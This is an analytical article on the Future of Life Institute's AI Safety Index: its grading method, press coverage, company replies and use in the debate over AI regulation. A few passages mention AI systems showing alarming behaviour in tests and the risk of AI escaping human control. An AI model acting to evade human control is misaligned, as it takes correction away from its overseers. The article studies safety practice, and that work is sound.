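# The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index: press coverage, use in policy debate and effect on companies

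## What the Index is and how it is meant to influence companies

The AI Safety Index is a report card on the safety practices of leading AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, has published it four times since December 2024. For each edition, FLI gathers evidence on these practices, and a panel of outside experts uses it to grade each company from A+ to F. The Index has no legal force. FLI relies on publicity, on the theory that a company will want a better grade if its own is published next to its rivals' grades.

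Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, founded FLI in 2014 with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others. It became widely known in March 2023 for an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable. In a press release, the Future of Life Institute (2025) called itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, and its home page lists "policy advocacy" in the United States and the European Union among its activities. FLI therefore lobbies for laws that would bind the companies whose grades it publishes, which invites doubts about the panel's neutrality.

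### How FLI makes an edition

FLI begins by choosing the companies. According to the full report of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it based the selection for the Summer 2026 edition initially on the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between competing models' answers. It also considered whether a company was still investing in top-end models, and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had fallen out of the top ten by then, but FLI kept it for one more edition, as it had done with Meta in the previous one.

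Staff at FLI then collect evidence on each indicator, which is a single practice or result, such as whether a company runs controlled trials of how much its model increases people's ability to cause harm. Most of the evidence is public: the technical documents that companies release with their models, research papers, policy documents, interviews and testimony by executives, results on standard safety tests, and news reports. FLI's indicators for safety frameworks come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative helped FLI judge whistleblowing policies.

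A company survey fills some of the gaps. FLI emailed the latest one on 20 April 2026. Nearly half of its 35 questions were about whistleblowing, and the rest were about outside testing before release, the use of new models inside the company, and safety teams and plans. The first survey, in 2024, had 85 questions, but FLI then limited it to subjects on which companies publish little. Answering is optional, but there is a small penalty for not doing so. In 2024, if a company did not engage, FLI lowered its transparency grade by one step, such as from a C to a C-. Since 2025, answering the survey has been a separate indicator.

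FLI puts all this material into grading sheets arranged by domain, the Index's name for each of the six areas it grades. A sheet defines every indicator, explains why it is included and presents what FLI found on each company, with links to the sources. Since the Winter 2025 edition, the sheets have also explained the relevant Chinese rules, because FLI had conceded a few months earlier that its method was "rather Western-centric". They compare the indicators with the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to show they meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Summer 2026 sheets add several American state laws, including SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires developers of the most advanced AI to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. FLI tells the panel to treat these rules as context, not as grading criteria.

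The panelists are academics and nonprofit leaders. FLI says it picks them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Each panelist reads the sheets in the areas they know and gives every company one letter grade per domain, against an absolute standard rather than on a curve. FLI sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one panelist may care most about outside testing and another about bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). As a result, a company cannot work out in advance how much a given reform would raise its grade. FLI also keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between B and D.

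The arithmetic after that is simple. FLI converts letters to numbers on the scale that American universities use for grade averages, takes the mean of the panelists' grades in each domain, and then takes the mean of the six domain scores. The full report for Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), gives enough detail to follow one company through. These are the domains with the scores of Anthropic, which came first:

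| Domain | What it covers | Indicators | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities that the company or outsiders have carried out on its current models | 6 | 3.18 (B) |
| Current harms | Results on standard safety tests, and safeguards such as watermarking and privacy | 7 | 2.43 (C+) |
| Safety frameworks | Published documents that say which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them | 4 | 2.65 (C+) |
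| Existential safety | Plans and research for keeping control of AI as capable as humans or more so | 4 | 1.22 (D) |
| Governance and accountability | The company's legal structure, its whistleblowing policy and its record with staff who speak up | 4 | 2.82 (B-) |
| Information sharing | Openness about models, risks and incidents, voluntary pledges, and positions on AI safety law | 10 | 3.74 (A-) |

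Anthropic's six scores average 2.67. On FLI's scale a C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so the company received a C+ and missed a B- by 0.03 points. Letter grades exaggerate small differences like this one. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in the following edition because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28.

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it contains. This matters most for existential safety, where every company does badly. Anthropic's other five scores average 2.96, which would be a B-, so including this domain lowered its overall grade by one step. FLI chose to grade it because the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address strategy for existential risk, and FLI argues that planning for such risk has become a pressing need. A reader who thinks existential risk is remote has reason to look at the domain scores rather than the overall grade.

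### The four editions

The counts in this table come from the report for each edition.

| Edition | Published | Evidence up to | Companies | Indicators | Panelists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11 December 2024 | 27 November 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 |
| Summer 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 |
| Winter 2025 | 2 December 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 |
| Summer 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 3 June 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 |

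The first report, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), has 11 December on its cover, but the web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists that edition under November. The Summer 2026 report gives only the month, so the day used here is the date of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), a news story on the results. FLI describes the Index as biannual, so a winter edition is due, but at the start of December 2026 its home page still showed Summer 2026 as the current edition.

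The first edition graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Later editions added DeepSeek (Summer 2025), Alibaba Cloud (Winter 2025) and the French company Mistral (Summer 2026). Four people have served on the panel for every edition: the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode.

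Comparisons among the last three editions are more reliable than comparisons between any of them and the first, because FLI rebuilt its list of indicators after 2024. The 2024 list included carbon offsets, which FLI has since dropped, and military work, which returned in Summer 2026 along with a new indicator on how companies respond to serious incidents. The other Summer 2026 indicators are the same as in Winter 2025. But the panel has changed slightly each time, and because panelists choose their own weights, a change of panelists can change a company's score.

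The time between the end of evidence collection and publication also affects how companies can respond. In Winter 2025 the panel graded OpenAI on GPT-5 and Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the time the report came out, they had released GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and FLI added a note that the grades did not cover these models.

### From grades to conduct

FLI has stated its aim a little differently in each edition. In 2024 it wanted to "incentivize responsible AI development" by promoting transparency and pointing out good and bad practice. The Summer 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), adds the aim of making risk management more visible and easier to compare. For the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute posted a video in which Tegmark discusses a "race to the top" on safety among the companies. The two-page summary of the Summer 2026 edition,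 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), gives the fullest account. It warns that competition may reward profit over safety, and says the Index should counter this by making practices visible and comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". The Index is also meant for policymakers and the public, and should help them tell real safety measures from empty promises.

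Tegmark put it more gently when the first edition came out, telling the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody." The DeepLearning.AI forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* reproduces the remark. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, he said the aim was to give the public "a clear picture" of where the laboratories stood.

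These statements are hard to fully reconcile. Reputational pressure works only if a bad grade is unpleasant, and an F next to a company's name in a press release is a kind of shaming, whatever the intention. In support of Tegmark's version, the grades come with advice. In Summer 2025 FLI listed steps by which each company could raise its score "with relatively modest effort". It told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had already done. With requests this specific, a company knows what it can do to improve its grade, and outsiders can check later whether it did so.

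FLI's theory combines several claims that could be true or false separately. It depends on the press reporting the grades, since few people outside the field will read a report of more than a hundred pages. Press coverage is the easiest part to check. FLI keeps its own lists of the outlets that covered each edition, but a long list shows only that the Index received attention.

For the Index to influence companies, they also have to care about it. A spokesperson's reply to a journalist is weak evidence that a company cares, because replying takes almost no effort. Filling in a long survey about internal rules is better evidence, and a company document that gives the Index as a reason for a decision would be better still.

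The Index could also influence companies through lawmakers. If a legislature uses the findings to write binding rules, companies must comply whether or not their grades embarrassed them. But a politician citing the Index does not prove that it influenced a bill. The politician may already support the bill and quote the Index because it is convenient, and the bill might have had the same text and votes without it.

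The Index matters most if it causes companies to change their practices, but timing alone cannot show that it has. SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice call for some of the same disclosures that earn marks from the panel, so a company that publishes a fuller safety framework after a poor grade may be doing so to comply with them. FLI notes in its Summer 2026 report that five companies published or updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Stronger evidence of the Index's influence would be a change that FLI had specifically asked for, that no law required, and that the company made soon afterwards.

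A rise in a company's grade does not prove that its conduct improved. FLI acknowledges in its reports that most of the evidence is public and that companies decide what to publish, which makes it "difficult to distinguish between poor transparency and poor implementation". In Winter 2025, for example, Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy, but its rules received the best assessment of any company's because it had described them in the survey. Without those answers, the panel would have had much less evidence to assess, even though the company's staff would have had the same protection.

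A company can therefore gain marks by publishing what it already does, and a careful but secretive company can fail. Disclosure has some value, since it lets outsiders criticise a policy and hold the company to it, but it is a smaller achievement than safer development. FLI cannot verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that their official reports are true. Some important practices are not graded at all. For example, FLI does not assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model, because companies rarely disclose it.

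## Press coverage and company replies, December 2024 to July 2026

Large news organisations covered all four editions of the Index. The first stories focused on how the companies ranked. By July 2026, the main story was that the companies, including those with the best grades, had gone back on earlier safety promises. Throughout, companies gave reporters few replies, most of them general, and journalists seldom asked how FLI had arrived at the grades.

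### December 2024: a ranking

FLI's press contact Hardin (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Index Released* that major AI companies have "significant gaps" in their safety measures. TIME covered the index under the headline "Which AI Companies Are the Safest—and Least Safe?" It began with Meta's F, which it contrasted with the company's talk of a "responsible" approach to AI. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C. The story included comments from three panelists, Russell, Maharaj and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. Maharaj said some companies were "not even doing the basics", and that Zhipu AI, xAI and Meta could do better on risk assessment simply by adopting existing guidelines. TIME quoted nobody from outside the panel and raised no doubts about the method. None of the six companies commented.

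IEEE Spectrum asked every company for comment, and only Google DeepMind replied. Its headline described "lousy grades", mostly Ds and Fs, accurately, since 28 of the 36 domain grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) are Ds or Fs. Tom's Guide, a consumer technology site, led with the lowest-scoring company in *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Meta scored 0.65 and xAI scored 0.75, so a difference of a tenth of a point gave Meta the only overall F and the headline.

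### July 2025: "unprepared"

FLI's second press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), still led with the ranking. It announced that the two companies had swapped places. OpenAI now had a C and Google DeepMind a C-, behind Anthropic's C+. Reporters were more interested in the finding that no company had scored above a D for existential safety.

The Guardian took the headline of *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025) from that finding. The story quoted an unnamed panelist who said no company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping such systems under control. It also quoted Tegmark, who compared the companies to someone about to open a huge nuclear power plant in New York City with no plan to prevent a meltdown. The London business paper City AM used the same comparison in *AI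 giants ‘fundamentally unprepared’ for dangers of human level intelligence*. The Guardian described FLI as a group that campaigns for safer technology and relies on an "unconditional" donation from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin.

Perrigo (2025) reported on the Index in TIME together with a study that SaferAI published on the same day. SaferAI had scored companies' risk management in percentages, and no company did better than "weak". Most of the story was about that study, and the main outside source was SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, who called Google's release of its Gemini 2.5 model without safety information an "egregious failure". The two studies reached similar conclusions but were not fully independent, because SaferAI supplies some of FLI's indicators. SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind, by 22% to 20%, while FLI's panel ranked Google DeepMind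 two places above Meta.

Google DeepMind's reply to both papers covered both studies. The company told TIME that the reports did not "take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts", or all of the industry's benchmarks. The objection is fair in principle, but the company's published statement gave no example of a practice that FLI had missed, so readers could not tell whether the omissions would have changed the C- grade.

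Neither paper reported a more specific caution that the Future of Life Institute had published on its results page. The institute warned that the failing grades of Zhipu AI and DeepSeek partly reflected norms such as self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It added that China already regulated advanced AI, so companies there had less need for voluntary policies.

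### December 2025: below standard

The third edition received the broadest launch coverage of the four, judging by the stories sampled here, and the most company replies. Reuters reported that company practices were "far short of emerging global standards". Both this phrase and Tegmark's line that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants" were in the press release from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran under the headline *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, connected the results to recent cases of suicide and self-harm involving chatbots. It also mentioned the October call for a ban on superintelligence, but attributed it to "a group including scientists" and did not say that FLI had organised it.

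Two of the eight companies answered Reuters. Google DeepMind said it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". xAI replied "Legacy media lies", apparently in an automated message. Reuters noted that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had been an early supporter of FLI.

An OpenAI spokesperson told NBC News, for its story *Leading AI companies' safety practices are falling short, new report says*, that safety was central to the company's work, that it tested its models both internally and with independent experts, and that it published its frameworks and evaluations to help raise industry standards. The spokesperson neither accepted nor disputed the company's C+. Sabina Nong, who investigates AI safety at FLI, told NBC that the companies fell into two clusters, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of the other five. NBC disclosed at the end of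 the story that the reporter was on a fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received money from FLI, and said the center had no input in NBC's reporting.

Other outlets concentrated on existential safety. In *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025), Axios noted that no company had scored above a D in that domain for the second edition in a row. It also said companies had largely ignored FLI's 2023 letter. Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025), written for Fortune and the newsletter Tech Brew, highlighted the low grades of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI and quoted no one but Tegmark. Neither story included a reply from a company or any criticism of the method.

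The Los Angeles Times took a local angle on the edition, reporting that two companies from the San Francisco Bay Area had the highest marks. Lee (2025), in *Mostly low grades for tech firms on AI safety efforts*, asked whether AI companies were keeping humanity safe and answered, "Don't bet on it". In the article, a copy of which is in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Index Scorecard Ranks Major AI Companies on Safety*, she wrote that every company "ranked below average" in existential safety. Companies cannot all rank below their own average, so the statement makes sense only if "average" means a C, as it traditionally does in American schools.

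### July 2026: broken promises

In the fourth edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places in the same order for the third time running, and Anthropic's score had barely moved, from 2.64 to 2.67 and then 2.66. The panel's charge that these three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development near a danger threshold was new. Axios led with this retreat and suggested that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), from the American public radio programme Here & Now, covered the index in the same way.

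The grades hardly show the retreat described in the headlines. In safety frameworks, the domain where one would expect weaker pledges to count, Anthropic's grade rose from a C+ to a B-, OpenAI's stayed at a C+, and Google DeepMind's fell from a C+ to a C. Anthropic's rise may be tiny, because its earlier score was only 0.05 points short of a B-. The headlines were based on the panel's written comments and FLI's summary of them. Grades and comments can differ because a company can publish a more detailed framework while removing one of its most important promises.

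The French news agency AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic ranked first but that the industry was failing to address existential threats. A Spanish version in the Paraguayan newspaper La Nación, *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe* (2026), noted that no company had received an A in any domain and gave more space than Axios did to the panel's criticism of Anthropic's military work. It carried no company reply. A month later, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), from the trade site eWeek, presented the grades as a vendor governance issue for businesses that buy AI services.

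The Future of Life Institute states on its web page that "no company exceeds C-" in existential safety in this edition, and at least one journalist repeated the figure. But the best grade on the scorecard in the institute's two-page summary is a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI share. Google DeepMind has a D and the other six companies have an F. The best grade in the first edition, in 2024, was also a D+, which Anthropic received.

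### Launch reports and passing mentions

The Future of Life Institute's lists of outlets that "featured" the Index make the coverage look more uniform than it was. For the 2024 edition, it lists ten articles with dates and titles. Six titles are about companies' results. The titles of the other four articles suggest a different main subject. These are a Fortune round-up of evidence on AI safety, a CNBC piece in which Tegmark argues for regulation, a TechCrunch article on AI that "gets stuff wrong", and a general article on risk management from Samsung's IT services company.

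The later lists name outlets but not articles. The Summer 2025 list includes Semafor, but a Semafor story from that July is mainly about SaferAI's study and then mentions the Index as "a similar analysis". The Guardian and City AM, also on that list, published full reports on the launch.

FLI also changed its list for Winter 2025, which had earlier named Semafor, Reuters, Axios, Quartz, NBC News, Mashable, Euronews and the Los Angeles Times. By July 2026 only Semafor, Reuters and NBC News remained, and FLI had added eight others, including The New York Times, the Financial Times, Nature and The New Yorker. The added publications are more prestigious, but the list gives no titles or dates, so readers cannot tell from it whether they reported on the results or mentioned them in a story about something else. Some launch coverage also repeated earlier reports. The story in The American Bazaar,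 a news site for Indian Americans, consists largely of quotations that also appear in the Reuters and NBC reports.

### Is the panel neutral?

Of the launch stories discussed here, only the July 2026 Axios report directly challenged FLI's neutrality. Axios said that FLI had long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panelists shared its concerns, naming Russell, Krueger and Maharaj. The day before the report, Russell had spoken at a United Nations conference in Geneva, where he described alarming behaviour by AI systems in tests as "big, flashing red warning lights". Most other outlets said less about FLI's views. Kulp called FLI a "watchdog" but mentioned its campaign against superintelligence, and the online summary for Here & Now described the Index as a "third-party review".

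FLI answers by pointing to its policy of choosing experts without conflicts of interest, which in 2024 led it to favour academics over people from industry. That policy addresses financial ties to the companies, but Axios was concerned with the panelists' opinions. In a statement for the Summer 2025 edition, Russell said that companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on systems "over which we will inevitably lose control". Someone who believes this can hardly give a good grade to any company's plan for staying in control. Krueger called the companies' lack of a strategy "horrifying" in 2024 and their lack of progress "scandalous" in 2026. Revanur's group, Encode, campaigns for AI regulation.

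Three facts weaken this criticism. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement warning of extinction, so the concern is not limited to the panel. The Summer 2026 panel also included Sharon Li, a machine learning researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. And many indicators concern plain facts, such as whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy.

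A more optimistic panel would probably have given higher grades for existential safety, and perhaps overall, but it is less clear that it would have changed the order of the companies. Six of the nine received an F for existential safety in Summer 2026, so that domain did not affect how those six ranked against one another. FLI could help settle this by publishing each panelist's grades anonymously.

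### Does the grading penalise open models?

Mistral, which came last in Summer 2026, was the only company to object to how the grading works. It releases open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises this approach. It said that customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can add the safety controls they need, so a review of Mistral's own controls is incomplete. The company also argued that openness is a safeguard, because otherwise a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

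EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, had already made a similar complaint about the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI companies disclose. The group argued that many of the questions assumed a company hosted its model as a service, and that the scoring rewarded long documents of little use to researchers. FLI's Index has some similar features. For example, it gives credit for safeguards that resist fine-tuning, the further training users do to adapt a model, and these safeguards are much harder to maintain once the model's files are public.

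But this can explain only part of Mistral's result. Mistral received an F in five domains and a D- in information sharing. FLI mainly advised it to publish a safety framework and describe its governance, which a company can do however it distributes its models. The panel also criticised the weak results of Mistral's models on safety benchmarks, and its leaders for playing down the risks of advanced AI. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which also release open-weight models, both received a C- for current harms, while xAI received an F.

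Independent journalist Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, pointed out to Tegmark that the top four were American companies with closed models, while most open-weight developers were near the bottom. Tegmark said the leaders might be ahead because they were American, or because they were the richest and had been at it the longest, but declined to speculate. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations. None of the launch stories in TIME, the Guardian, Reuters, NBC News, Fortune or Axios quoted an independent expert who disputed the Index's method, so the criticism readers saw came from reporters and from companies with poor grades.

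### The "safest" company with a C+

TIME's first headline was about which companies were safest, and Anthropic has ranked first in every edition. Krishan opened his July 2026 article by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world", a judgement he attributed to independent experts. The ranking supports only the weaker claim that the panel rated Anthropic above its competitors. In Summer 2026 Anthropic led five of the six domains, but it received a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety.

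The panel had criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. According to Krishan, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know how the system had been used. Amodei also said that even its use in such a strike would not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. Nong told Krishan that the red lines are flawed because they exclude certain uses, not certain outcomes. Anthropic prohibits the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and in February 2026 it lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use.

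This criticism had little visible effect on the grades. FLI treats military use as a current harm, and Anthropic's grade for current harms rose from a C+ in Winter 2025 to a B- in Summer 2026. That domain has nine indicators, so good results on privacy or standard safety tests can outweigh serious doubts about military work. FLI still advised the company to adopt stronger safeguards for military uses of its AI.

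The argument over Anthropic's reputation continued after the launch. On 18 November 2026, before the company's planned stock market listing, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), signed a coalition statement against what the signatories called Anthropic's "safety" branding. They objected that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first.

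## Use in policy debate and in the campaign for binding rules

FLI makes the most visible use of the grades in the debate over AI law, presenting them as evidence that voluntary safety measures have failed. The many factors it asks the panel to consider include whether companies support or oppose safety laws. There is far less evidence that lawmakers or official bodies rely on the Index.

### FLI's own advocacy

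In its Summer 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) linked poor results to the lack of a "common regulatory floor". A few motivated companies had adopted stronger controls while others neglected basic ones, and FLI said this showed "the inadequacy of voluntary pledges". An FLI newsletter that reported the same grades also welcomed the EU Code of Practice, under the heading "A Win for Safe AI in Europe!"

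Tegmark made the case more bluntly in December 2025. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, he followed his comparison with restaurants by complaining that American AI companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards". He told Kulp that he wanted "an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines in the United States. A company would have to convince experts that a model was safe before selling it. He said that a new sandwich shop near Times Square needs a health inspection before it opens, but a company could release superintelligence without one. He blamed the companies' poor results on the lack of regulation, since even a well-meaning company has an incentive to release a product before its rivals do.

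The comparison is accurate about approval before sale, but it is an exaggeration if it means that AI companies faced no rules. California had already passed SB 53, as Kulp noted. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its public release, which the Future of Life Institute describes in its Summer 2026 report.

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar national campaign for federal and state AI safety rules. It is unclear whether the campaign's materials quote the Index's grades. FLI also works with governments on projects that have no obvious connection to the Index. In March 2026, for example, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI on a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion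 apps. Politicians may therefore listen to FLI for reasons unrelated to the grades.

### Policy positions inside the grades

One of the ten indicators in the information sharing domain is a company's engagement with AI safety regulation. Future of Life Institute staff record what each company has said about particular bills, what it has told officials, and which trade associations lobby on its behalf. The institute's Winter 2025 grading sheet suggests what each letter grade should mean for the whole domain. To fit the description of an A, a company must disclose a great deal and advocate "publicly and legislatively" for stronger standards. Mixed or neutral positions on regulation fit a C, and messaging that "actively undermines safety regulation" fits an F.

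In the Winter 2025 edition, the panel gave Anthropic credit for endorsing SB 53. It marked OpenAI down for opposing SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, and for supporting a federal law that would override state AI laws. Meta received the lowest score in the domain, partly because its leaders had dismissed existential risk and the company had lobbied against SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the RAISE Act, New York's bill on advanced AI.

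The Summer 2026 sheets also covered political money, including Anthropic's $20 million donation to a group that supports AI safety rules. They listed Leading the Future under OpenAI. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped set up that group, which has raised more than $125 million to fight "burdensome regulation". OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly.

This information is worth collecting because AI companies have technical knowledge that lawmakers need, and the public should know if a company that promises caution is lobbying against rules that would require it. But a company may also oppose a bill because it considers it badly designed. OpenAI argued that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, and even Anthropic said in endorsing SB 53 that it would prefer federal rules. Panelists who treat opposition to a particular bill as poor safety practice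 are taking a side in that dispute.

The evidence is also sometimes inconsistent. In Summer 2026 panelists criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, but the Future of Life Institute had listed the company as having "No public stance" on the bill in their grading sheet. The sheet also mentioned a letter in which OpenAI urged California's governor to align with federal and global frameworks.

Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed FLI's October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing it, which goes far beyond SB 53 or the EU Code. In Winter 2025, Zhang Peng of Z.ai was the only chief executive of the eight companies who had signed, and panelists gave Z.ai credit for it. A few employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had signed, but none of their leaders had. Signing seems to have had little effect on the grades, since Anthropic received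 an A- in the domain and Z.ai a C-. A further indicator is whether a company answers FLI's survey, so two of the domain's ten indicators measure how a company responds to FLI.

In Winter 2025 FLI also told both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to "reduce lobbying against state-level regulations focused on AI safety". By Summer 2026 it was advising both to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments. The newer wording is easier to defend because it is based on the companies' own promises and does not depend on every state law being a good one.

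This risks circular reasoning. If companies lose marks for opposing AI laws, their low marks are not independent evidence that the laws are needed. As a rough test of how much this matters, the table compares each company's overall Winter 2025 score with its average across the five domains other than information sharing.

| Company | Overall score | Without information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.46 |
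| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.17 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.04 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Seven of the eight companies would have scored lower without the information-sharing domain, so the domain cannot explain why the grades are low. The exception, Meta, would have risen from sixth place to fourth. This test is crude, because the domain also covers matters such as incident reporting, and outsiders do not know how much weight each panelist gave to lobbying. Lobbying could still affect a close result, such as OpenAI's fall to a C in Summer 2026. OpenAI would have kept its C+ if it had scored about 0.12 higher in information sharing, where panelists singled out its shifting position on state laws.

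### The EU Code of Practice as a reference point

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) printed detailed provisions of the EU Code in its Winter 2025 grading sheets. For example, the Code asks companies to report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that. In the same table, FLI said it had found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

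One of the edition's key findings was that companies' practices fell below the Code and other emerging standards, although the Code was only meant as context for the panel. The shortfalls included a lack of independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. The finding was the panel's judgement rather than a regulator's ruling. It rested mostly on public evidence, and companies may tell the authorities things that they do not publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the Code, and xAI had signed its safety and security chapter, while Meta had declined to sign. For the companies that signed, the finding is more damaging than a low grade, because they had accepted the standard themselves.

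FLI intends these comparisons partly for lawmakers, and says they can show how well existing rules shape company behaviour and where governments may need to regulate further. The state laws it added in Summer 2026 include the RAISE Act and SB 315, a bill the Illinois legislature passed that year. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI said in the company survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. A legislator working on reporting rules could learn more from this table than from OpenAI's overall grade.

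### From a C+ to a law

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) bases its case for binding rules roughly on the argument that, after years of voluntary pledges, the best company earns only a C+ because companies that slow down for safety lose ground to competitors that do not. FLI concludes that companies will not solve the problem on their own and that governments need to set rules that bind all of them. Its Summer 2026 report ends with the panel's view that the credibility of AI safety "can no longer rest on self-governance".

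Whether a C+ is alarming depends on the grading standard, and some panelists set a very high one. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 press release, Russell said he was looking for proof that companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. He said the companies admitted that the risk could be as high as one in three. A panel that graded companies only against the best current practice in their industry might have given Anthropic an A, and the same evidence would then have seemed to support leaving the companies alone.

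The weakened pause commitments are better evidence for binding rules than the grades are. Companies changed their own promises, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do, and a law would have been harder to abandon.

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the option of a slowdown or pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, their support applies only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under verifiable terms. Neither SB 53 nor an American "FDA for AI" could meet that condition, which would probably require an international agreement.

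The grades also do not show which national law would help. Mistral, a French company, came last in Summer 2026 although the EU is a leader in AI regulation, a contrast that FLI calls "European dissonance". A company can therefore be based in a strictly regulated market and still get a very poor grade. But this is weaker evidence against regulation than it may seem, because the EU's rules also apply to the American companies that sell their models there and so do not explain why Mistral did worse. FLI also stopped collecting evidence while some European compliance deadlines were still approaching.

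China is a better test because several of its rules were already in force. Chinese law requires visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content and requires companies to report certain incidents to the authorities. In Winter 2025 panelists commended both practices, and the Future of Life Institute wrote that Chinese rules gave companies "stronger baseline accountability" than their Western counterparts on some indicators. But it found no binding national rules in China that explicitly addressed the most extreme risks, and all three Chinese companies received an F for existential safety, as did xAI and Meta. Chinese law seems to have produced the practices it required without making companies more careful in other areas, which supports regulation only if lawmakers specify the practices they want.

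On its Summer 2026 results page, the Future of Life Institute told the Chinese companies to move beyond "passive deference to regulation" and said that deferring entirely to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity" on existential safety. This criticism fits awkwardly with Tegmark's proposal for an FDA for AI, which would make satisfying the regulator a company's main duty. The two positions are compatible if the regulator covers extreme risks, which Chinese rules do not yet cover.

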